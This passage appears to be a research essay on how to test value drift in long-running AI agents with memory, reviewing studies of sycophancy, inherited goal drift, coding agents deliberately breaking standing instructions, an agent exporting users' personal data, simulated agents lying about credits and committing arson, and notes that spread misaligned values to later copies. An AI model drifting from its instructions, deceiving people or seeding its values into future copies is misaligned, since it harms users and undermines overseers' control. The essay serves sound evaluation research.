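The researchers then tested whether five models would tell these users that they were wrong. They used ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask others to judge their behaviour, all cases in which the forum had blamed the person asking. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no context, with the student's real conversations, with a memory profile that a model had extracted from those conversations, and with synthetic conversations.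 The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with synthetic conversations | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points | +16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points | No significant change |

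Claude Sonnet 4 became 33 points more sycophantic with a memory profile but only 2 points more with real conversations. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

The similar effects of synthetic and real conversations on GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini don't show that synthetic histories can replace real ones, because the synthetic conversations didn't imitate the students' conversations. The researchers joined together random ChatGPT-generated exchanges about facts and writing that contained nothing about the student, and matched only their length to each student's history. The study shows that the type of context matters, and that even irrelevant text can make some models more agreeable. To isolate the effect of a history being synthetic, the researchers would have needed invented conversations about the same topics with a user of similar personality and views.

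The large effect of the memory profiles is also hard to interpret, because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. For four of the five models, even the real conversations contained another model's replies, because the students had talked only to GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the researchers excluded 55 percent of the synthetic contexts and 38 percent of the real ones because the model responded with nonsense.

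A test of the office assistant should insert the history in the form that the deployed agent would see. If the product gives its model a short profile with an instruction to personalise, a test that uses the full conversations could miss most of the change.

### Transcripts that already contain drift

Another model's transcripts can even cause drift that the agent would not have developed by itself. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to care about the environment instead. The researchers measured drift as

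drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and T is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, this is simply the share of the money in the wrong stocks.

GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, while the newer models showed practically no drift. The newer models then continued for ten steps from a GPT-4o-mini transcript that already contained drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

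A new model takes over the old model's investments as well as its transcript. In the version with a changing goal, many models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones. This broke their instructions to use the whole budget, but it seems milder than adopting a new goal. The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first. Only Qwen3-235B showed much drift there after taking over from a GPT-4o-mini that had been pressured to drift.

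The transcript can also come from the model itself. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed their instructions to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, following the pattern in their own earlier actions.

If a laboratory used GPT-4o-mini's transcript in place of the first 30 steps of a Qwen3-235B deployment, it would report drift that Qwen3-235B did not develop when it took those steps itself. The same experiment is a much more realistic test of what happens when a developer replaces an agent's model and gives the new model the old one's records.

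Inserted transcripts can also hide drift, because models sometimes detect text they didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that models often returned to their usual answers after an inserted passage, even when they didn't identify it as foreign.

### A matched test

The best way to check a synthetic history is to have one copy of an agent live through some events, give a second copy memories of the same events, and run the same tests on both. Cheng and colleagues' comparison has roughly this design, but it measures recall, and a drift experiment would have to measure values. For the office assistant, the measure could be the percentage of test invoices it pays without asking.

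A laboratory could do this with the 432 five-minute sessions that fit into its 36-hour run. It would plan the user's requests, emails and invoices in advance, and prepare five versions of the assistant:

1. **Lived.** The assistant works through the sessions with a simulated user and writes its own memories.
2. **Copied.** A fresh copy receives the finished memory store from the lived run.
3. **Transcripts.** A fresh copy reads another model's transcripts of the same planned events and writes its own memories.
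4. **Entries.** A generator writes memory entries from the list of events, without seeing the lived memory store.
5. **No memory.** The assistant takes the tests with an empty memory store.

The tests should run on frozen copies, as in Alisch and colleagues' experiment, so that a test invoice can't become a memory and affect later sessions.

The copied version should behave like the lived one, apart from random variation. If it doesn't, the copying has probably lost something, such as the dates on which the assistant last used each memory. If the copied version matches but the transcript version doesn't, then taking part in the conversations matters. If only the entries version differs, the likely cause is what the generator recorded. The no-memory version shows whether there was any drift to reproduce, since two versions could match because neither changed.

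The events can't stay exactly the same, because some depend on the assistant. If it pays the wrong invoice in session 50, the user will complain in session 51, and the original plan doesn't include that complaint. The laboratory could therefore run the entries version twice, once from the original plan, which is all it would have if it skipped the sessions, and once from a record of what happened in the lived run. If only the second matches the lived run, the generator writes realistic memories but the plan misses events that the assistant causes.

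The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept. Suppose the percentage of invoices paid without asking varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten lived runs and ten inserted ones, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 4.7 points, so there could be a gap of 4 points even if the test finds "no significant difference". Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 23 runs of each kind. Pairing each lived run with an inserted run for the same invented user may reduce the number of runs needed, and also shows whether the history works for individual users or only on average.

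Even if the lived and inserted versions matched after 432 sessions, that would not justify using a synthetic history of 3,000. Running the tests after 100 and 200 sessions as well would help show whether the gap between the versions grows. If it keeps growing, a longer synthetic history will probably be even less accurate.

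## Running sessions back to back

An agent that works through its own sessions also writes its own memories, so researchers don't have to guess what it would have recorded. They can compress the schedule by skipping the hours between sessions, simulating the date, shortening the sessions, or dividing them among several copies of the agent.

### Skipping idle time

With 20 five-minute sessions a day, the office assistant works for 100 minutes and is idle for more than 22 hours. Running the sessions back to back removes the idle time, and the assistant still does all of its work.

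The rest of the world keeps changing during the skipped hours, so the laboratory has to simulate what would have happened. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a model runs online stores, and the software follows a fixed routine whenever the clock jumps to the next morning. It charges storage costs, turns the previous day's demand into orders, cancels shipments that missed their two-day deadline, delivers new stock and updates the store's reputation. Without the deadline check, late shipments would carry no penalty, and an agent with a memory might record that deadlines don't matter.

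The agents in *CoffeeBench* (2026) run six firms that trade with each other for 90 simulated days. An agent with nothing to do can skip the rest of the day, but the simulation wakes it that same day if an offer or a message arrives.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method. Its simulated phone has email, a calendar and other apps, and the software keeps a queue of future events ordered by time. When the agent calls a tool to wait, the simulation goes straight from one event to the next, so simulated hours pass in minutes. Events can also depend on each other. For example, a colleague's reply can arrive only after the agent has written to that colleague.

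The order of sessions matters for memory too. For example, a user might tell the assistant in March that it may pay small invoices without asking, and in May, after a mistake, that it must always ask. If the laboratory shuffles the sessions, the permission may come after the instruction that replaced it.

The laboratory also has to end each session before starting the next. If it runs a day's 20 sessions as one conversation, the assistant can still see all the earlier text and hardly needs its memory store. A memory system that writes a summary at the end of each session would also write one summary a day instead of 20.

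### Keeping one clock

The simulated clock has to either jump forward only while the agent waits, as in *SCLATE*, or advance by a set amount for each action. A clock that always ran 120 times faster than normal would not work, because a five-minute session would take up ten simulated hours and 30 seconds of computation would take up a simulated hour.

Froger and colleagues found that models completed far fewer tasks with deadlines, such as ordering a cab if coworkers haven't replied within three minutes, when the clock included the time spent generating text. With that time included, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting completed none of these tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 8.1 percent. Without it, they completed 34.4 and 26.7 percent. Over six months, an assistant that kept missing deadlines would accumulate complaints, and memories of those complaints, that an assistant with instant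 responses would not.

Many business simulations measure time by the agent's actions. *AutoVend* (2026) names at least seven benchmarks in which agents run shops or vending machines over simulated time. One of them, *StoreBench* (2026), includes a task that covers 365 days. It limits the number of operations in each period and moves to the next period when the agent reaches the limit or ends the period early, so a slow model can do as much in each period as a fast one. Measuring time this way can still distort an agent's habits. In *CoffeeBench*, a business command takes 30 simulated minutes but writing notes takes none, so the simulated clock doesn't limit how much effort an agent puts into its notes.

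When the agent controls the clock, simulated days are also a poor measure of experience. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a vending-machine simulation, advanced the clock by between five minutes and five hours for each tool call and let the agent skip to the next day. It stopped every run at 2,000 messages, which usually took five to ten real hours. The longest run covered 222 days, at about nine messages a day. A run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that went badly wrong used 1,076 messages in about 18 days, or 60 a day. Researchers should therefore report the number of sessions and memory writes as well as the dates.

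Every part of the system should also use the same simulated clock. If emails carry simulated dates but the memory store uses the computer's clock, six months of notes will appear to span two days. A search for what the user said last month will find nothing, and memories that should fade with time will stay. The agent might notice the mismatch, infer that it is in a test and behave differently.

### Shortening the sessions

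The laboratory can also fit more sessions into 36 hours by making each one shorter. This is risky if drift builds up within a session, and two experiments suggest that it can.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row. Each agent had a file of standing instructions to put one value above another, such as fast payments above repeated security checks. In half of the experiments, the code also contained comments in favor of the opposite, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to warnings about auditors and fines. After each request, a program checked whether the agent had broken its instructions. The researchers tested three pairs of values in both directions, with and without the comments, on three models, and ran each experiment ten times.

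GPT-5 mini showed the clearest drift, when its instructions favoured speed and the comments favoured security. By the ninth request it was breaking the instructions in every run. The rate of deliberate violations, as judged by a second model, rose from 0 to 100 percent over the same period. A test that stopped after the first request or two would have missed nearly all of this drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the same instructions.

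GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted toward security or privacy, against instructions that neglected them. In one experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy and exported users' personal data after comments that anonymous data was less useful.

The agent's context and the pressure from the comments both built up over the 12 requests, so we can't tell from the experiment which one caused the rise. Saebo and colleagues also say their codebases were small and their instructions somewhat contrived, because the instructions had to force a yes-or-no choice. If the drift depends on text in the model's input, it would disappear in a new session unless the agent had saved something to memory.

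*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall, Nguyen and Imas, 2026) studied repetitive work. The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document. For half the agents, a manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. The other half had to revise adequate work five or six times without being told what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's politeness and whether workers who performed poorly might be "shut down and replaced", and tested all 32 combinations. Each agent then answered a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7. The main experiment had 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

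Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, but the average shift was only about 2 to 5 percent of the scale. The largest effect, in Sonnet, was 0.6 standard deviations, which sounds much bigger than the shift on the scale because the answers varied so little. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not. Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference. Cutting the revisions to save time would therefore have removed the only treatment that had a clear effect.

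Hall and colleagues interpret the answers cautiously. They describe the agents as playing a role that fits the situation, and some of the agents' writing showed awareness of being in a study. The survey also doesn't show whether an agent that criticises the system would work any differently, which the researchers plan to test next.

### A hundred agents for one week

The coding study totals 360 runs and 4,320 requests, but no agent went beyond 12 requests. The main work experiment has slightly more sessions than the office assistant's 3,600, but every one was an agent's first session.

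Large totals can hide this difference. One office assistant has 140 sessions in a week, so 100 copies have 14,000 in total, which a single assistant would take 100 weeks to reach. If f(n) is the drift after n sessions, the 100 copies give us 100 measurements of f(140), and the single assistant gives us one of f(14,000). Averaging across the copies makes the estimate of f(140) more precise but doesn't measure drift in later sessions.

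The invented threshold curve from earlier jumps at session 2,000. With that curve, all 100 copies would be paying about 1.4 percent of invoices without asking when they stopped, but the single assistant would reach the jump in week 15.

The same mistake is easy to make in the 36-hour rerun. One assistant can't finish all 3,600 five-minute sessions in that time, but nine copies can each finish 400 in a little over 33 hours. The laboratory could then accurately report running all 3,600 sessions, even though no copy had got past day 20. Combining the nine memory stores afterwards would not help much, because each would cover only the first 20 days.

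A one-week test can miss failures that appear later. In Backlund and Petersson's vending machine tests, all nine models eventually stopped selling anything in at least some runs. The average day when sales stopped ranged from day 8 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to day 102 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3-mini made money at first, but later spent long periods only waiting for the next day, and its net worth fell around day 150. A hundred separate one-week runs of o3-mini would mostly have shown the business getting started.

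These models were from early 2025, and they failed through lack of competence, not because their values changed. The reported drop in tool use after about day 120 is also hard to interpret because each run was limited to 2,000 messages, so only agents that used few messages per day could get that far.

Parallel copies are still useful for measuring how much runs differ, and they don't have to start from the first session. A laboratory could run one assistant to session 3,000, copy its memory store and the state of its email and calendar, and continue with ten copies from there. This would show how much runs can diverge after that point. But all ten copies would share the same first 3,000 sessions, so the laboratory would need several long runs to find out whether those sessions were typical.

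### Notes that reach other copies

Separate copies also can't influence each other, whereas deployed agents may share a memory store, a codebase or a company's chat channels. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that a rare tendency could become common through this kind of sharing. In its example, an AI occasionally objects to how its developer handles AI welfare. In a few sessions it writes a note that makes later copies of the model more inclined to act on the issue. Some of them write further notes, and the concern eventually becomes strong enough to motivate serious misbehaviour. Values that give an AI a reason to influence later copies spread more easily, because they also give it a reason to write the notes.

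A simple calculation shows why this would be hard to see in a short test. Suppose that each note leads on average to r notes a week later. Starting from one note, the expected number after k weeks is

N = r^k

If r is 1.2, one note becomes an average of 1.2 notes after one week and about 115 after 26 weeks. If r is 0.9, it becomes 0.9 after one week and almost none after 26. A one-week test would therefore have to distinguish an average of 1.2 notes from 0.9. If the copies are isolated, the test would also measure the wrong r, because a note could only reach later sessions of the same copy.

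Redwood Research also warns that a developer may be able to generate a synthetic memory store as large as the real one, but not reproduce the long process of writing, reading and keeping that determined which memories survived. One of its proposed countermeasures is to split memory into several independent stores, so a laboratory that isolates its copies has already applied a protection that the real deployment may not have.

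The threat is speculative, and Redwood Research says it knows of no clear example, but the work experiment provides evidence for one step of it. In a 320-session follow-up, Hall and colleagues asked agents to write a short note for a future instance, then gave the notes to new agents whose work was accepted quickly. The new agents that received notes from agents with the repetitive work shifted in the same direction as the writers, although the notes rarely mentioned politics. The researchers call this result preliminary. Because they requested the notes and stopped after one handover, the experiment doesn't show that the attitudes would keep spreading.

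To include this kind of spread, a laboratory has to run the copies together on one simulated clock. Otherwise a copy that has reached May could leave a note for one still in March. *CoffeeBench* keeps its six firms on a shared clock and randomly orders actions that fall in the same minute.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues studied five worlds in which agents could influence each other continuously. Each world had ten agents with different roles, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, and a town with more than 40 locations. The agents kept a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. They could pass laws with 70 percent of the vote. They also had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and an agent whose energy reached zero died.

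Four worlds used one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. Everything else was the same, including rules against violence, theft and arson. The rules were not entirely clear, because the prompt called violence criminal but also listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, one of the agents' needs.

The paper describes the run both as 15 real-time days and as 15 days of simulated time. These are probably the same 15 days, because the world follows New York time with live weather and news, and its daily log runs from March 29 to April 14. The compression ratio was therefore about 1. The paper reports that Smallville, the town in *Generative Agents*, ran for one to seven simulated days. Project Sid, in which the company Altera AI placed large groups of agents in the game Minecraft, covered 12 game days in four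 hours, a ratio of 72. But each game day lasted only 20 minutes, so the agents had four hours of experience.

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and say the general outcome was consistent. The figures below come from one representative run per world. The crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, as counted in the researchers' post on their company's website. The last column counts deceptions that the researchers confirmed against the simulation's records.

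| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Grok agents were all dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents died within seven days because they didn't do what they needed to survive. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour.

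Much of this seems to come from how the models behaved from the start. The first punch in the Grok world came on day 1, and the victim hit back within the same minute. In the Gemini world, crimes accumulated at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that the agents' tendency to commit them changed little. In the mixed world, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. Seven of the ten agents had died by then, which is a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have developed some restraint.

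The worlds diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues say that their general outcomes were essentially fixed by then. They hope that early data could therefore predict how a long deployment will end. That seems plausible for survival and crime, but deception in the Claude world is a counterexample. A model that checked every logged action for violations flagged nothing there on the first nine dates, then 29 actions from April 7 onward. Eighteen were confirmed deceptions, mostly agents claiming to have no credits when they had some, and the other 11 were part of experiments the agents had announced. Although the 29 actions came from only about six episodes, a one-week run would have shown no dishonesty in the world that ended up with the most confirmed cases.

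Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model broke the rules in its own world and in the mixed one.

| Model | Violations in its own world (% of actions) | Violations in the mixed world (% of actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The paper calls these changes normative drift, meaning that agents adapt to the norms of those around them. (Its counts for individual agents in the mixed world add up to 237 violations, not 352, and it doesn't explain the difference.) Claude's change consists of three actions by one agent, Kade. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from her twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, so they look more like retaliation than a lasting change in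 values.

The tenfold drop for Grok is more striking, but the comparison is uneven. One population had ten Grok agents, which kept retaliating against each other for four days. The other had three Grok agents among other models, and they filled only three of the ten roles. A better test would keep an agent's model and role the same, move it to another population and back, and see whether its behaviour changes and then reverts.

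## Language models playing the users

The agents in Emergence World dealt mainly with each other, but the office assistant works for a person. In a shortened run, it therefore forms most of its memories from a simulated user's requests and reactions.

### Building a simulated user

The instructions for a simulated user start with a persona. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gave each simulated user nine attributes, such as age, occupation, personality and spending habits. The instructions also need a goal and the facts that the user may reveal. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) prints an example from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if there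 is no suitable keyboard. The instructions also contain an order number, a postcode and the opening line.

The simulated user also needs a rule for when to stop. Wang and colleagues asked the model after every reply whether to end the conversation. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained a simulator to write an end marker once it had mentioned everything the user wanted. They scored its messages against a detailed list of those wants but showed it only a vaguer description, so it couldn't score well by copying the list into its first message.

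An invented exchange shows how feedback from such a user could change the office assistant. The instructions say that a €500 invoice from a printing firm should be for €450, and that the user will mention this only if asked. She writes, "Please pay the printer." The assistant pays €500 without asking. She replies, "Perfect, thank you!" and ends the session. Her feedback can now enter the assistant in two places:

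- **Memory:** After the session, the assistant writes a note that the user is happy for it to pay the printer without checking. It reads the note when the next invoice arrives.
- **Training:** Another model reads the conversation and scores it 9 out of 10. The next fine-tuning update makes the assistant more likely to pay without asking.

A real user who noticed the mistake might have written, "You overpaid. Ask me first." The note and the score would then have had the opposite effect.

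Training methods differ in how directly they use the simulated user's reaction. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), two judge models score each whole conversation from 0 to 10. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), the simulator writes a private thought before each message, and a coaching model turns the thought and the message into a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gives most weight to the words in the agent's reply that become more likely when the agent can see the note. An unrealistic thought can therefore affect the agent even if it never appears in the simulated user's messages.

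### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with real people. They recruited 451 participants in the US for 165 airline and retail tasks, and three different people did each task. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. The first four compare behaviour, such as the percentage of turns that contain a polite word. If the figure is M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

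100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns and people in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds on tasks of similar difficulty. For the sixth, people and models rate the same conversations, and the score falls as their ratings differ more. The table shows the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and one of the weaker ones. The column for people shows how closely separate groups of participants matched each other.

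| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 32.6 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.9 |
| Clarification and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 46.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 44.9 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.4 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 59.2 |

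The overall index is a poor way to choose a simulator for a drift experiment because it gives communication style, including the use of dashes, as much weight as the reaction to errors. An assistant's values probably depend much more on whether its user objects to mistakes than on the user's style.

Most simulators were too cooperative. In one task, a person playing a customer returning an air purifier gave just a name and postcode, had trouble identifying the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, only 1 percent of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's turns. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators.

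The simulators also reacted weakly to errors. When the agent brought up the wrong flight reservation, the human user refused to confirm the changes and twice repeated that it was the wrong one. In the same task, the agent told GPT-4o that a reservation was not for the trip it wanted to change. GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the examples suggest, because the researchers counted certain words in all of the user's turns, not only those that followed an agent's error. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.1 also scored close to people on this measure.

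GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also 0.83 points higher, on a five-option scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. The benchmark's automatic score would not be a good replacement for these ratings, because of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6 percent successful.

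Newer models still seem to cooperate too much when they play users. Phan and colleagues report that an agent succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 percent of τ-bench tasks when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, compared with 63.6 percent when people did. However, they name GPT-5.5 as the agent, while Zhou and colleagues got the same 63.6 percent with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, some of the difference may come from a better agent.

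### Whom the simulators represent worst

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first compared simulators on all 115 tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A laboratory that changed its simulator halfway through a run could easily mistake a difference of that size for drift.

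The researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty to compare simulated users with people. The agent succeeded in 50 percent of the tasks with simulated users and 45.2 percent with people in the US. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the success rate was zero with simulated users and 30.8 percent with people, while on a moderately easy group it was 60 percent with simulated users and 39 percent with people.

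Part of this mismatch is probably a selection effect, because the researchers sorted the tasks using the same five simulated runs that they later compared with people. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent fails in all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the tasks that scored zero were probably not as hard as that score suggests.

This can't easily explain the differences between groups, because they all worked from the same pool of tasks. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for both Indians and AAVE speakers, 17.6 for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans and 13.0 for SAE speakers. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE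 speakers than with SAE speakers (39.4 percent compared with 50.6 percent). A drift experiment with the usual simulators would therefore be least informative about some of the people the agent already serves worst.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulators. Over months, a real user's mistakes and misunderstandings would also enter the assistant's memory.

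### What these errors could do to drift

Both studies measured single tasks, and the agents kept no memories between them. What follows is therefore inference.

Feedback that is too positive could strengthen a bad habit sooner than real use would. Suppose that each time the office assistant pays an invoice without asking, the habit gets one unit stronger if the user accepts it and four units weaker if the user objects. If the user objects to a share q of these payments, the average change per payment is

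(1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q

In an invented example, a habit scores −0.5 with a real user who objects 30 percent of the time, so it fades, but +0.5 with a simulated user who objects 10 percent of the time, so it grows. A simulator that is somewhat too agreeable could therefore reverse the direction of the drift as well as change its speed.

Users' anger, boredom and departure also put pressure on an assistant or its developer. A user who is tired of the assistant's questions may ignore them, complain or cancel the subscription, and a developer who sees cancellations will look for the cause. The simulated user, however, takes part in all 3,600 sessions. Its instructions say when to end a session but usually not when to stop using the assistant altogether. Researchers could ask it after each session whether it would come back, but GPT-5.1's inflated answers about reuse suggest that it would keep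 coming back for longer than a real user would.

Some errors in simulating users could lead researchers to underestimate drift. For example, a simulated user who gives every detail at the start leaves the assistant little reason to guess, so a habit of guessing may never develop.

Suh and colleagues provide the closest evidence that a simulator's faults carry over into a trained agent. They trained copies of a small assistant with reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots.

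When the ordinary model played the user in training, the assistant's score in simulated conversations rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained version only 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1 percent of the time. The study measured helpfulness rather than values, but it shows that real users can barely notice a change that looks large in the laboratory.

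### Better prompts, better training and mixed users

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be less polite and more difficult. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The new prompt made the model less polite and had it reveal information more gradually, but it also made the model too uncertain, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues limited polite phrases, the match improved for Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English but worsened for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the model an Indian name and city improved the match with Indians by 7.9 points, while the Kenyan version worsened the match with Kenyans by 8.6 points.

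*AutoSim* (2026) found a similar limit in simulated web searches. The model playing the user averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Several rewritten prompts changed averages like this one, but a classifier could still tell the model from real users. Changing the model's weights worked better than rewriting the prompt.

Gul and colleagues trained a user simulator, UserLM-2.0, by fine-tuning a model on users' messages from real chatbot conversations, then rewarding it for covering its goal and for fooling a detector of simulated users. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because the simulator learned only a narrow set of tricks against a fixed one. They counted a conversation as valid if it covered at least 80 percent of the goal, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and fooled at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46.2 percent of UserLM-2.0's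 conversations were valid, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator, 6.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2 percent for real conversations.

Even if 46.2 percent of conversations were valid, more than half of the office assistant's 3,600 sessions would have to be discarded or repeated. The laboratory could repeat the invalid sessions, but only before the assistant stored memories of them. UserLM-2.0 also learned only from chatbot conversations, in which users have no files to open and no agent's work to check. For goals with seven parts, its rate of valid conversations fell to 12.6 percent.

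Phan and colleagues also trained their simulator on 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as hiding what the user really wants, changing the requirements and refusing to answer questions. They report that purpose-built simulators came within 10.3 percentage points of the human success rate on τ-bench, while every general-purpose model they tested was off by at least 14.9. Agents trained with their simulator also did better with nine other simulated users, but the researchers did not test those agents with people. In *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, the more realistic simulators were harder to control. A drift experiment may need that control, for example to keep a user equally patient in every run.

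*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that profiles of real users improved its simulators, as measured by how closely the simulators' messages and ratings of assistants matched people's. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, simulating users with random invented descriptions, such as "impatient", also produced a better assistant, though not as good as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

A laboratory can also mix several simulators. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, sorted conversations into 500 types of user behaviour and compared how often each type occurred with real users and with 24 simulators. On their measure of the gap, zero means identical behaviour. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.246 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.248, and choosing between them at random for each conversation reduced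 the gap to 0.226. The gap between two groups of real users was only 0.028. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, produced a larger gap than using Gemma alone.

Choosing a simulator at random for each conversation would not suit the office assistant, because its user would seem to change personality several times a day. Using one simulator throughout each run and different ones across runs would be better.

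### Correcting for the remaining error

A small group of people can show how far a simulator is off. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a correction on survey questions about diet, economics and politics. In its simplest form, it is

corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

The first average covers a large simulated population, and the second covers a small group of people for whom the researchers have both real and simulated answers. In the full version, a factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of the simulated answers when they are unreliable.

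Suppose simulated users object to 10 percent of the office assistant's unapproved payments. The laboratory shows 100 of these payments to both people and simulated users. People object to 32 and the simulated users to 12, so the corrected estimate is 10 + (32 − 12) = 30 percent.

In the surveys, the simulated answers alone were wrong by 35 to 86 percent on average, depending on the method. With answers from 100 people and the full correction, the error fell to between 3 and 5 percent. Most of that accuracy came from the people, since the corrected estimates were about as precise as 101 to 107 human answers alone.

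Correcting the final figure doesn't repair the run, just as it doesn't when memories fade by the clock. Before starting the run, the laboratory would have to measure the error, adjust the simulator until the simulated users object about 30 percent of the time, and check it with different people.

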